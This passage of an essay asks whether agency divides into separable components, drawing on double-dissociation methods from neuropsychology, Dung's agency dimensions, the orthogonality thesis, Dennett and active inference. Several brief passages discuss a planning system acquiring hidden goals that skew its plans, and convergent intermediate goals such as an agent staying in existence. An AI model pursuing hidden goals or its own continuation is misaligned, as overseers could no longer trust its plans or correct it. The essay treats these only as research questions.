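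Different kinds of damage can also act at different times. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a network to form past tenses, which it did perfectly when intact. When they removed 80 per cent of its connections before training, it scored 75 per cent on regular verbs and 22 per cent on irregular ones. When they instead hid the regular ending in 60 per cent of the examples, to imitate a child who cannot hear it well, it scored 38 per cent on regular verbs and 97 per cent on irregular ones, so a single system produced a large crossover. However, both damaged networks learned under abnormal conditions, whereas the inference from HM and KF concerns people who had developed normally before the damage. The example is therefore a strong warning about disorders present from childhood but a weaker one about adult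 injuries.

### Pure cases and circularity

Another influential critique that Davies mentions, Van Orden, Pennington and Stone's *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* (2001), argues that the method is circular. Hardly any patient loses exactly one ability. W.B., who could read no invented words, also misread some familiar ones. To treat W.B. as a pure case of damage to one reading route, a researcher has to dismiss the other errors as unimportant, usually because of a theory that already assumes the route exists. The pure case then appears to support that theory. Someone who did not already believe in separate routes would see a patient with impaired reading and a mixture of good and bad scores.

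The criticism is fair when researchers keep the patients who fit their proposal and exclude the rest. It is less damaging to the general assumption of modularity. That assumption does not specify the components or which tasks share them, so evidence from patients can still count against a particular proposal.

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) shows how double dissociation can mislead. Glymour asks which theories researchers could tell apart if they had an unlimited supply of patients, and represents each theory as a diagram with arrows leading from inputs through hidden modules to outputs. Damage deletes modules or arrows, and a patient keeps an ability only if every path it needs survives. A method succeeds if its answer is eventually the right diagram and does not change after that, even if the researcher cannot tell when this has happened.

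People who can hear or see a word and then say or write it have four abilities: repeating, taking dictation, reading aloud and copying. Suppose all four pass through one shared module. A patient who can still repeat and copy must then have both inputs, both outputs and the module intact, and so must also be able to read aloud and take dictation. A single patient who can repeat and copy but cannot take dictation would refute this model. That patient would be compatible with a different modular model, in which each input has its own connection to each output, because any combination of the four abilities could then be lost.

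This approach also makes pure cases less important, because it uses the whole set of patterns that patients show, whether or not any two of them form a double dissociation. Some differences would still stay hidden. Patients could never show whether a module is one part or two parts in a row, for example, because both designs allow exactly the same losses.

Glymour's encouraging conclusion depends on treating each module as either working or gone. Shallice and others suppose that a damaged module may keep some of its capacity, so that the most demanding tasks fail first. Damage to the shared module could then abolish dictation alone, so a patient who had lost only dictation would no longer refute the diagram. Two tasks could even use the same two modules and still doubly dissociate. In Glymour's example, the tasks are naming rectangles and naming ovals. The first module handles rectangles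 more easily, and the second handles ovals more easily. Slight damage to the first would leave a patient able to name only rectangles, and slight damage to the second, only ovals.

Glymour calls the attempt to identify modules from patients' losses "hopeless" on these assumptions alone, but thinks it can succeed if researchers have good independent evidence about how much each task demands of each module. Some of that evidence can come from healthy people. For example, Bullinaria recommends checking models against reaction times and the ages at which people learn different words.

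### What both sides accept

Davies replies to the critics that every science has to choose between rival explanations, and remarks that nobody publishes papers called "Reaction times don't mean much". On this view, the damaged networks have helped the field by adding to the explanations that researchers must compare.

The critics mostly want the same comparison. Ganis and Chater think double dissociations are interesting data for building and judging theories, and object only to giving them special status. They want researchers to use evidence from neuroscience to narrow the possibilities, as Davies does with the location of the damage. Neither side thinks two patients with opposite losses can settle the matter without a theory of how people perform the tasks.

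They also agree that a single patient can be strong evidence against a particular model. When damaged, Bullinaria's single-route reading networks make M.P.'s sort of mistake with words such as "pint", but they cannot reproduce the opposite pattern, W.B.'s lost ability to read invented words. Despite his doubts about double dissociation, Chater cites that pattern as a challenge to some network models of reading. Bullinaria points out that modules working one after another, rather than side by side as in Coltheart's model, might explain both patients.

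## The view that agency comes apart

To look for double dissociations in agency, researchers first need a theory of what its components are and how a system would behave without one of them. Some philosophers and AI researchers divide agency into parts that an agent needs, while others divide it into scales on which whole agents differ. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, is about which agents could exist.

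### Four components

On one simple account, agency has the same four components as the route-planner example: goals, a world model, planning and the capacity to act. People who use this division often call the world model "situational awareness" because it has to cover the agent's own circumstances as well as general facts.

People regularly supply these components to one another. A coach can be a planning advisor, who supplies only a plan to a client who already has a goal, knows the situation and will act. A doctor who examines a patient and prescribes treatment to follow at home is a planning oracle, who supplies knowledge of the situation as well as a plan. Someone who builds a website to a customer's brief is more like an agentic tool, a helper who carries out a task and solves the problems that come up. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma as the patient would have wished is an autonomous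 agent acting for someone else, and supplies everything except the goal.

| Case | Goals | World model | Planning | Capacity to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach and client | Client | Client | Coach | Client |
| Doctor prescribing home treatment | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Patient |
| Web designer and customer | Customer | Customer for the wider situation, designer for the details | Customer chooses the task, designer works out the steps | Designer |
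| Doctor treating a patient in a coma | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |

One party can easily plan for another because a planner can work from a description. A client can describe a situation and a goal to a coach, and the coach can suggest an action even if the coach doesn't share the goal. The party with the goal need not be able to plan at all. For example, a company is only a legal entity, but the law can give it a goal, such as making money for its shareholders, and its directors do the planning.

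These arrangements are good evidence that different parties can supply different components of agency. They are weaker evidence about what is inside each party, because the coach and the doctor are complete agents with their own goals, and a coach who sets those goals aside for an hour still has them.

People who favour this split can accept that limit, because they claim only that an agent needs all four components in some form and that someone could build an agent in which the four are separate. Their claim allows that in a person or a single neural network, the same machinery might serve as several components at once, and there might be no way to point to any one of them.

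It is also uncertain how well the components would work separately. Agents often act to learn more, as when a plumber takes a tap apart to find the fault. What they need to know depends on their goals, so a world model that developed alongside certain goals may serve others badly.

Planning may be especially hard to separate from goals. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it, which suggests that planning for a goal doesn't require having it. But developers who train a system to plan well for any goal might accidentally give it goals of its own, and these could distort its plans. Developers could check this by giving the system many unrelated goals and seeing whether its plans keep favouring some outcome that none of those goals requires. A system that only ruled out certain plans would look different, like a friend who never suggests anything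 illegal but has no hidden aim.

Other lists divide agency differently. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) includes goals, memory and a "policy generator", which works out what to do from goals, observations, memory and the available capabilities. By this definition, a language model that keeps nothing from one exchange to the next is not an agent, because it has no memory and does not pursue goals across interactions. The policy generator can produce a plan, a single action or a revised subgoal. Damage to it could therefore change what a system is trying to do at a given moment, and an observer might mistake the change for damage to the system's goals.

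*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system, called Scientist AI, designed to separate a world model from goals. It would develop theories about the causes of what it observes and use them to estimate the probability of answers to questions. It would have no lasting goals, and its only actions would be its answers. The paper assumes that removing any one "pillar" of agency is enough to end agency, but the design restricts two, goals and the means of acting, as a precaution. The paper also considers how the system might still become an agent. If it were built and worked as intended, it would provide half of a double dissociation, a good world model without goals. It would also divide the world model itself, which would include extensive knowledge of the world but none of the system's own situation.

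### Profiles of whole agents

Each of Dung's five dimensions is a scale rather than a part of agency. A system's profile is its set of scores on all five, which Dung pictures as a point in a five-dimensional space.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Something with a very low score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain outcomes, and choosing actions by the value of what they lead to | A pocket calculator |
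| Autonomy | Starting to act unprompted, and learning about the world instead of relying on built-in knowledge | A chatbot that waits for a prompt |
| Efficacy | Changing the physical world without anyone's help | A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only the eyes |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over a long period | A bacterium |
| Intentionality, or acting for reasons | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons and revise them | A bacterium |

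Dung can sometimes still say that one system has more agency than another. Let *a*₁ to *a*₅ be the scores of system A, and *b*₁ to *b*₅ those of system B. A has more agency overall if

*aᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ* for every dimension *i*, and *aᵢ* > *bᵢ* for at least one.

In many pairs of systems, each scores higher than the other on some dimension of agency. A bacterium moves and affects its surroundings unaided, so it scores higher on efficacy than a person with locked-in syndrome, but the person scores far higher on planning and acting for reasons. On Dung's account, neither has more agency overall.

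An agent can have two different scores without having a separate part for each. A car's top speed and fuel consumption are different measurements, and one car can be faster while another uses less fuel. But both measurements depend on the same engine, and top speed is not a part that can be removed. If one agent did better on the first score and another did better on the second, that would be good evidence that no single number can replace the two scores, but much weaker evidence that either agent has a part for each.

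A system's score can change while the system stays the same. Dung gives video-game AI a low score for efficacy because it acts only in a virtual world. Connecting the same program to a suitable robot could raise its efficacy. Ordinary software that gives a language model tools and a loop in which to act can have a similar effect.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also uses profiles, with autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality as the dimensions. It applies them to the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo's driverless car. The profiles are meant to help people govern AI, for example by matching the amount of oversight to a system's autonomy. A regulator can do that without knowing whether autonomy has its own mechanism. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also do not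 require agents to have mental states like those of people.

Changing one dimension of agency alone is easy in a story. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used scenarios in which an AI system had more or less autonomy while its efficacy, generality and goal complexity stayed the same. The researchers could therefore study how autonomy affects people's judgements about what caused an outcome without finding or building a system whose autonomy could change by itself.

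Double dissociation may be much harder to show in a working system. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets out five dimensions that researchers can score separately but that affect one another. For example, a system that learns better can form more detailed goals, and a system that keeps track of events over time can build a more complex model of its surroundings. Changing how such a system learns might therefore change several scores at once.

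### Intelligence and final goals

The orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

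In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky defends the idea by imagining aliens who offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People who accepted the offer would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips. They would ask how many paperclips each policy would produce and look for one that produced many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer the same question just as well. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, on which such an agent is possible, from a strong form, on which building it involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

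The orthogonality thesis covers only final goals. Bostrom argues that intelligent agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as staying in existence long enough to achieve those final goals. An agent adopts intermediate goals because of what it knows and how it plans, so they are likely to change when its intelligence does. A researcher who tested whether goals are independent of intelligence by recording intermediate goals could therefore find a link even if the thesis were true.

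Bostrom allows some exceptions even for final goals. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motives, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Having a goal may also require connecting the goal to the system's decisions, which takes processing power.

None of this implies that an agent has one part for intelligence and another for goals. The difference is clearest in the logical form of the two claims:

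- **Orthogonality:** for almost any level of intelligence and any final goal, some possible agent has both.
- **Separate parts:** a given agent has one part that holds its goals and another that provides its intelligence.

Different agents can together make the orthogonality claim true, and each may have a different design. For the route planner that stores every turn in a table, an engineer could compute one table for drivers who want the fastest route and another for drivers who want the prettiest, with a careful and a careless version of each. Every combination of skill and preference would then exist, but no table would have a separate part for the preference that someone could remove while leaving the skill.

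Yudkowsky says the thesis asserts only that at least one suitable agent exists among all possible designs, and that some designs accept only certain goals. For example, the theoretical design AIXI-tl can care directly only about its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would not be easy to make it care about creating diamonds in the world. Bostrom suggests that the thesis could hold even for a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires. He adds that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build.

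The thesis also leaves open what an impaired goal would be. A system can be better or worse at reasoning, but its goals can only be different, so a machine that counts sand is not a damaged version of one that cures diseases. Sternberg's approach avoids this problem because it requires only that each component can change without the other. Researchers would need to change what a system pursues without affecting how well it plans, and change how well it plans without affecting its final goals.

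### Predictions for the test

A split into *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to compare, each with two opposite patterns of dissociation. The four-component split therefore predicts 12 single dissociations, and Dung's five dimensions give 20 combinations. The table covers all six pairs from the four-component split, two from Dung's account, and Bostrom's pair of intelligence and final goals. Most of the examples are imaginary, and an asterisk marks those that are hard to describe without begging the question.

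| Split | First intact, second impaired | First impaired, second intact |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and planning | A traveller wants to get home but chooses steps that lead elsewhere* | A route planner can find a way to any destination but has no destination of its own* |
| Goals and world model | A driver wants to visit a friend but has the wrong address* | A system predicts events accurately but does not try to bring any of them about |
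| World model and planning | A person knows every road but cannot combine them into a route | A person finds the shortest route through a map that is wrong |
| Goals and capacity to act | A person with locked-in syndrome still wants things | A robot can move freely but moves at random* |
| World model and capacity to act | A person with locked-in syndrome knows what is happening in the room | A robot can move freely but has no idea where anything is |
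| Planning and capacity to act | A person with locked-in syndrome can plan a day but not carry out the plan | A robot can make any movement on command but cannot put movements in a useful order |
| Autonomy and efficacy | A video-game character acts unprompted but affects only a virtual world | A robot cleans a house unaided, but only when someone tells it to |
| Planning and acting for reasons | A program looks many moves ahead but cannot reflect on why it chose a move | A person can explain and reconsider each act but never looks beyond the next one |
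| Intelligence and final goals | A system reasons as well as before but now pursues something else* | A system pursues what it always did but reasons badly* |

The traveller who goes the wrong way might be planning badly or planning well for a different goal. The same problem arises with any agent's policy, which is a full account of what the agent would do in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that nobody can uniquely divide a policy into a goal and a way of planning for it. Suppose one chess program aims to win but always picks the move it rates worst, while another aims to lose and always picks the best move for that. The two can play the same games, so nobody could tell from their moves whether the goal or the planning was at fault.

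Watching the programs in more situations would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a reasonable preference for simple explanations cannot separate the true division from some badly wrong ones. They conclude that an observer also needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observations alone cannot supply. The same difficulty affects both patterns for intelligence and final goals. Since the proof concerns behaviour, evidence from inside a system might help, but only if researchers could tell which internal changes affect its goals.

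The driver at the wrong house presents a similar problem, because a change in goals can cancel out a change in beliefs. A standard theory of choice assumes that agents pick the action *a* with the highest expected value,

sum over all states *s* of *p*(*s*) · *v*(*a*, *s*),

where *p*(*s*) is how probable the agent thinks a state of the world is, and *v*(*a*, *s*) is how much the agent values the result of the action in that state. Multiply each probability by some positive number *k*(*s*), chosen so that the new probabilities still add up to one, and divide the matching values by the same number. Every product stays the same, and so does every choice.

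For example, a driver might raise their estimate of the chance of snow from 20 to 40 per cent, which would lower their estimate for clear weather from 80 to 60 per cent. If the driver also came to care half as much about what happened in snow, and a third more about what happened in clear weather, their decision about whether to carry snow chains would not change. Asking the driver how likely snow is would show whether their estimate had changed, but only to someone willing to trust the answer.

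The remaining asterisks depend on definitions. Dung argues that a robot that moves at random is not an agent, because its independence serves no purpose. In Dung's view, a system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to score above zero on any other dimension. Four of the 20 combinations are therefore impossible if goals are completely absent, and failing to find them would provide no evidence about how agents work. Dung treats the other four dimensions as conceptually independent, so a system could be high on any of them and low on the rest.

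Two researchers could agree on everything the route planner without a destination does and still disagree about whether it shows a dissociation, because they use different definitions. Someone who uses the four-component split can count it as planning without goals. On Dung's account, it may be more like the pocket calculator, which has no goals because there is no state it keeps working towards. It would then score zero for planning too, however good its routes were.

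## The view that agency is one pattern rather than a set of parts

There are three main arguments against splitting agency into parts. The first is that goals and beliefs are ways of describing a system's behaviour, and that nobody can attribute either without the other. The second is that the components of agency affect one another too much for damage to stay within one of them. The third is that an agent is something that keeps itself in existence, and that its goals and knowledge are both aspects of how it does this. These arguments imply different predictions about damaged agents, so a double dissociation would be stronger evidence against some of them than others.

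### Agency as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the object's composition. In the design stance, the observer assumes the object will work as its maker intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do what best serves those desires. Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way.

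On this account, an observer has to attribute beliefs and desires together. Most people in a room could count how many of the others wear glasses, but few do because most don't care. Dennett's rule is therefore to attribute to a system the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests, so an observer who has no idea what the system wants cannot say what it believes. The observer also needs to know what the system believes to say what it wants, because people want whatever they believe will get them the other things they want.

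In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) give a mathematical version of this view. They describe an agent by an imagined environment that includes a success signal and in which the agent's behaviour maximises the chance of succeeding at least once. This environment represents both what the agent believes and what it wants. The goal even affects how the beliefs change. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an agent has just succeeded and is now in a room where the left button brings a second success. There is a 10 per cent chance that it failed and is in an identical-looking room where only the right button brings success. Because a second success is worth nothing, the agent should press the right button. An observer could then describe it as believing that it is in the less likely room.

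An obvious objection is that anything can count as an agent on these terms. A lectern does exactly what it would do if it wanted above all to stay where it is. Dennett answers that this description predicts nothing that people did not already know. McGregor and colleagues prove that any system whose behaviour involves no chance is the uniquely best agent for some imagined environment, such as one in which any other behaviour would make success impossible. They admit that their mathematics cannot yet distinguish useful descriptions from empty ones.

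Dennett thinks agency is a real pattern in behaviour, not just an observer's interpretation. Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers would still miss something if they did not see that many other movements would have placed the same order. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates this with grids of 900 black and white dots. A grid contains a real pattern if someone could describe the grid more briefly than by listing every dot. "Five black bars, with these exceptions" is such a description, and it can be correct even if the process that made the grid contained no bars. In the same way, a person's behaviour might fit a pattern of beliefs and desires that matches no set of structures in the brain. Two observers might even attribute different beliefs to the same person, disagree about some of what she will do, and be right equally often. Dennett thinks there might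 then be no further fact about which observer had found her real beliefs.

He expects damage to make such cases more common. Just as nobody can draw the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier, there may be no fact about exactly what people believe and want when they deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. On this view, a lesion changes which description fits a system best, or leaves it with no good description.

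An experiment by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, shows how much the best description can depend on the observer. A triangle moves around a small grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. A program compares two explanations of its path. A "device" reacts by rule to whatever is in front of it, while an "agent" heads for a balloon and sometimes makes mistakes. If the two are equally likely at the start, then

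P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) ÷ [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

The program classed a triangle that ran in circles as a device, and a second triangle as an agent even though it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. A third triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The table shows how badly each explanation fitted the third triangle's path, measured as the negative logarithm of the path's probability under that explanation.

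| Explanation of the third path | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Agent that may change its goal | 30.3 |
| Device | 64.5 |
| Agent with one fixed goal | 92.1 |

An observer who had not allowed for changes of goal would have called this triangle a device. Suppose a brain injury made an animal abandon its goals more often. One observer might see the same agent with less stable goals and another might see something that was no longer an agent, but neither would have found a missing part.

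No double dissociation could refute this view, because two patients with opposite losses would just need two different descriptions. But a description can be partly right, which gives people who split agency a way to argue for their view. If someone smudges one bar in Dennett's grid, the shortest description is probably "five bars, with the left one smudged". The most useful description of HM might similarly be "an ordinary man who forgets new events within a minute". If some patients were best described as ordinary people with only their beliefs changed, and others with only their desires changed, the pattern itself would have divisions. Dennett could accept this. It would support the claim that beliefs and desires can change separately, but not that each has its own place in the brain.

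Dennett also says something about what is inside an agent. The control unit of a simple thermostat could regulate the water in a tank equally well, so its handful of "beliefs" could be about almost anything. If engineers gave it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would need a much more complicated interior, which would suit far fewer other jobs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test of whether a system's internal physical states could stand for beliefs about hidden facts, and whether the system acts as well as possible given those beliefs and some goal. This test still judges the beliefs and the goal together.

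### Whether agency depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to agency as a whole in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice the observer makes. The boundary of a person feeling their way with a stick may or may not include the stick. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could count as having that goal. A fixed rule for responding to inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. They call the full set of choices a reference frame and leave open how to choose one. Their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof.

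In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) treat agency as a status that people attribute to one another and to things, not a property that an individual has more or less of. They cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others did not. On this view, a system could gain or lose agency without changing internally, if the people around it began to treat it differently. Damage to the system would affect its agency only by changing how they treat it.

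Neither argument shows that agency is a single thing. The velocity of a passenger walking through a train depends on whether it is measured against the train or the ground, but in either frame the passenger can speed up along the carriage without moving faster across it. Agency could likewise have several components in every frame, and the definition that Abel and colleagues use already has four conditions. Their argument does give researchers a reason to fix the frame before looking for dissociations. If an examiner counted a blind patient's stick as part of the patient before an injury but not afterwards, the patient would seem to have lost an ability that the injury did not affect.

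### Components that shape one another

The argument from coupling is that an agent's goals and knowledge are not independent, even if both are real states inside the agent. A birdwatcher and a property developer who walk through the same wood will learn different things about it. The birdwatcher may plan to return at dawn to identify a call, and what she hears then may give her a new goal. After years of this, her knowledge, plans and goals fit one another.

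Some worry that a strong planner might acquire aims of its own, which would be one case of coupling between planning and aims. If the same training process produced a system's planning skill and an aim, the two might depend on the same mechanisms. Damage that removed the skill would then also remove the aim, and researchers would never find a case in which only one survived.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports part of the argument by proving that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. The proof shows how to recover that model from the agent's choices. For example, a robot pushing a door that sometimes sticks could be given a choice between two goals, one met if the door opens on more than six of the next ten pushes and the other if it opens on six or fewer. A competent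 robot will choose the likelier one, so its choice gives a clue to how likely the door is to open according to its model. Repeating the choice with other numbers narrows the estimate.

Let *P* be the true probability that an action has a certain result, and *P̂* the estimate recovered from the agent. Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then

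|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If the door opens half the time, an ideal agent that can handle 51 steps must estimate that probability to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often must be equally accurate if it can handle 101 steps. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover a useful estimate from the choices of agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part.

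The theorem therefore rules out one half of a possible double dissociation, because no agent could be good at a wide range of long tasks while having no information about how its environment works. The opposite case, a good world model in a system that achieves nothing, remains possible. The theorem is about achieving goals, not having them, so the driver with the wrong address can still want to visit a friend. It also does not imply that the world model is a separate part. If a route planner stores every turn in a table, someone could recover much of the road map by following the turns, although no section of the table is the map.

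Richens and colleagues point out that their result completes a set of three relations. An agent's world model and goal determine what it should do, its behaviour and world model give evidence about its goal, and its behaviour and goal reveal its world model. Despite this close connection, one of the three can change while another stays the same. A field's length and width determine its area, and its area and length determine its width, yet a farmer can lengthen the field without widening it. Similarly, a change of goal could alter an agent's behaviour without changing its world model.

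People who split agency can add that parts which depend on each other can still be damaged separately. The heart and lungs cannot work for long without each other, but a doctor can tell heart disease from lung disease, especially early on. Timing could matter just as much for agency. If an injury took away the birdwatcher's interest in birds, she would still recognise their calls the next day, and researchers who tested her then would find a dissociation. Ten years later she might have forgotten most of the calls, and a test might find both the interest and the recognition gone.

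Double dissociation threatens this argument more than the other two. The strong version says that damage to any component immediately impairs the others. It would be false if, soon after the damage, some subjects had lost one component but kept another intact, and other subjects showed the reverse. A weaker version, which says that the components need one another to develop and to keep working properly, could still be true. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same patients or animals for long enough to see whether the other components also became impaired.

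### Agency as self-maintenance

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from the fact that living things keep themselves from falling apart. On this account an agent is a boundary that persists. The boundary is a "Markov blanket", a set of states that separates the inside from the outside in the following sense:

p(inside, outside | boundary) = p(inside | boundary) × p(outside | boundary).

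Someone who knew the state of the boundary would learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. A bacterium's boundary includes the receptors through which its surroundings affect it and the tails it swims with. To persist, the bacterium has to keep its condition within certain limits, and proponents argue that it can do this only if it observes its surroundings and learns about them.

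The theory treats goals and beliefs as the same sort of thing. An agent has expectations about what it will sense, and it tries to reduce the mismatch between those expectations and what it does sense. It can revise the expectations or act to make them come true. For example, if a person's body "expects" to be at 37 degrees and they feel cold, they can put on a coat. That expectation works as both a prediction and a goal, so damage to it should affect both. Damage that destroyed the boundary would end every component of agency together.

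Critics have looked for systems that do not fit this view. Bacteria that lived long enough in perfectly uniform surroundings might lose all ability to sense and learn, but they would still repair themselves and reproduce. A program that recommends videos might keep people watching for a steady number of hours a day without doing anything to preserve itself, because engineers maintain its servers. Proponents can call the program a tool rather than an agent, but then agency is linked to self-maintenance partly by definition. Rocks are another possible counterexample. Proponents say that a rock has no real interior, since a push on its surface moves all of it, but critics reply that the equation could hold for a rock as well as for a cell.

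People who split agency into parts have a more direct reply, because self-maintenance and planning each seem to occur without the other in hospital patients. Someone in a coma may go on breathing and keep a steady temperature while pursuing no plans. Someone with paralysed breathing muscles may depend on a ventilator to stay alive but still plan a holiday. A defender of active inference could answer that the second patient, the ventilator and the nurses together form a system that maintains itself. That answer moves the system's boundary to save the theory. Abel and colleagues say an observer always has to make this kind of choice.

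Active inference's claim that goals and beliefs are both expectations is also hard to test. If a drug changed what an animal pursued without changing what it knew, a defender could say that the drug had altered one expectation but not the others. Still, active inference is easier to test than the intentional stance. McGregor and colleagues note that active inference researchers are concerned with a system's internal states and usually look for one privileged set of beliefs, whereas McGregor and colleagues' own framework allows every set that fits the behaviour. A double dissociation could count against active inference if its proponents said beforehand which expectations had to change together.

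## Which patterns of results rule out a single system

Damage to a single system can easily produce some pairs of opposite cases, but under fairly mild assumptions it cannot produce others. An invented agent with made-up scores shows the difference. The agent is a program that moves around a simulated town, and on each trial someone gives it a target, such as the bakery. Its goal score is the percentage of trials on which it heads for that target. Its planning score is the percentage on which it takes a short route to whatever place it heads for, even if that place is not the target.

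### One system with two amounts of damage

Suppose the agent uses one memory both to hold its target and to compare routes. Holding the target takes about half of the memory, so the goal score stays high until more than half is lost and then collapses. Comparing routes uses all the available memory, so the planning score falls steadily from the start.

| Memory left | Goals | Planning |
|---|---|---|
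| 100% (undamaged) | 98 | 95 |
| 75% (mild damage) | 95 | 60 |
| 30% (severe damage) | 10 | 20 |

A single system can produce what looks like a double dissociation. Mild damage leaves the agent better at goals than at planning, and severe damage leaves it better at planning than at goals. But the two damaged agents differ only in how much of the same memory they have lost, and the mildly damaged one scores higher on both. Shallice called such a pattern a resource artefact, because it arises when losing one shared resource affects two tasks differently.

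Bates and colleagues describe two hypothetical patients who have lost 25 and 70 per cent of the same capacity and doubly dissociate in this way. Both seem equally unimpaired on a third task, where performance drops only after a very large loss. An examiner's findings can therefore depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

The same thing happens in artificial networks. Bullinaria's *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* describes a network with 100 hidden units that learned regular and irregular items, some of which appeared 20 times as often as others. After mild damage, the network did better on frequent irregular items than on rare regular ones, but after heavier damage this reversed.

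Researchers could recognise a resource artefact more easily if they knew how each score falls as damage increases. Bates and colleagues point out that healthy people reveal little about this because they score near the top on everything. A researcher can remove a program's memory in small steps and plot both scores against the amount removed.

### Why a crossover is stronger

Now suppose that two other damaged copies of the agent have these scores:

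| | Goals | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Straying copy | 20 | 90 |
| Meandering copy | 90 | 20 |

The straying copy usually takes a short route toward the wrong place, while the meandering copy usually takes a long route toward the right one. Each does better than the other on the ability it has kept, so the results form a crossover.

Shallice argues, in Davies's account, that a single system cannot produce this pattern if losing capacity never improves a score. In a single system, a copy's goal and planning scores both depend only on how much capacity it has left. The meandering copy has the higher goal score, so it must have more capacity left than the straying copy. Its planning score must then be at least as high as the straying copy's 90, but it is 20.

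This argument compares goal scores only with goal scores, and planning scores only with planning scores, so it doesn't matter whether 90 for goals is as good as 90 for planning. It does matter for the table of mild and severe damage. If the researcher counted slightly longer routes as short, the planning scores would rise, and the mildly damaged agent might no longer seem better at goals than at planning.

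Many definitions of double dissociation require each patient to be within the normal range on one task and below it on the other. Davies warns that even this may not exclude a resource artefact. Suppose the normal range for planning starts at 80, and two agents with different amounts of damage both have a true planning score of 80. By chance, the mildly damaged agent might score 79 and the severely damaged one 81. If the severely damaged agent has also lost most of its goal score, the two meet the definition, even though the two-point difference in planning is due to chance. The differences between the two cases therefore have to be reliable on both tasks.

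Shallice's argument also holds only if damage reduces a single quantity. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Dissociations, Confounding Factors and Modularity* reports a crossover produced by two kinds of damage to copies of the network. The argument does not cover this result, because no single number described how much capacity each copy had left. Damage can also improve a score. For example, an agent that stops to inspect every shop might head for its target more reliably after losing the ability to recognise shops.

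### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. In their model, a process has a level *p*, and the scores on two tasks depend on it:

*t*₁ = *g*₁(*p*) and *t*₂ = *g*₂(*p*).

The level could be how much attention the navigating agent gives to its target rather than to its map, instead of a capacity that damage reduces. Increasing this attention would raise the goal score and lower the planning score. A low level could then produce the straying copy's scores, and a high level the meandering copy's. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, makes the same point about brain measurements, where one signal may rise and another fall as a single process changes.

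Dunn and Kirsner therefore recommended looking for a reversed association, in which two scores move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. The navigating agent's scores show this pattern if the researcher includes the undamaged version. From the undamaged agent to the straying copy, the goal score falls from 98 to 20 and the planning score falls from 95 to 90. From the straying copy to the meandering copy, the goal score rises from 20 to 90 while the planning score falls from 90 to 20.

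One process cannot explain this if *g*₁ and *g*₂ are both monotonic, meaning that neither ever changes direction. For smooth functions,

d*t*₂/d*t*₁ = (d*t*₂/d*p*) ÷ (d*t*₁/d*p*).

Neither rate on the right ever changes sign, so their ratio can't either, and the two scores must always move together or always move in opposite directions. The three agents contradict this. Their goal scores of 20, 90 and 98 give their order along the dial, whether from low to high or high to low. In that order, their planning scores are 90, 20 and 95, which fall and then rise.

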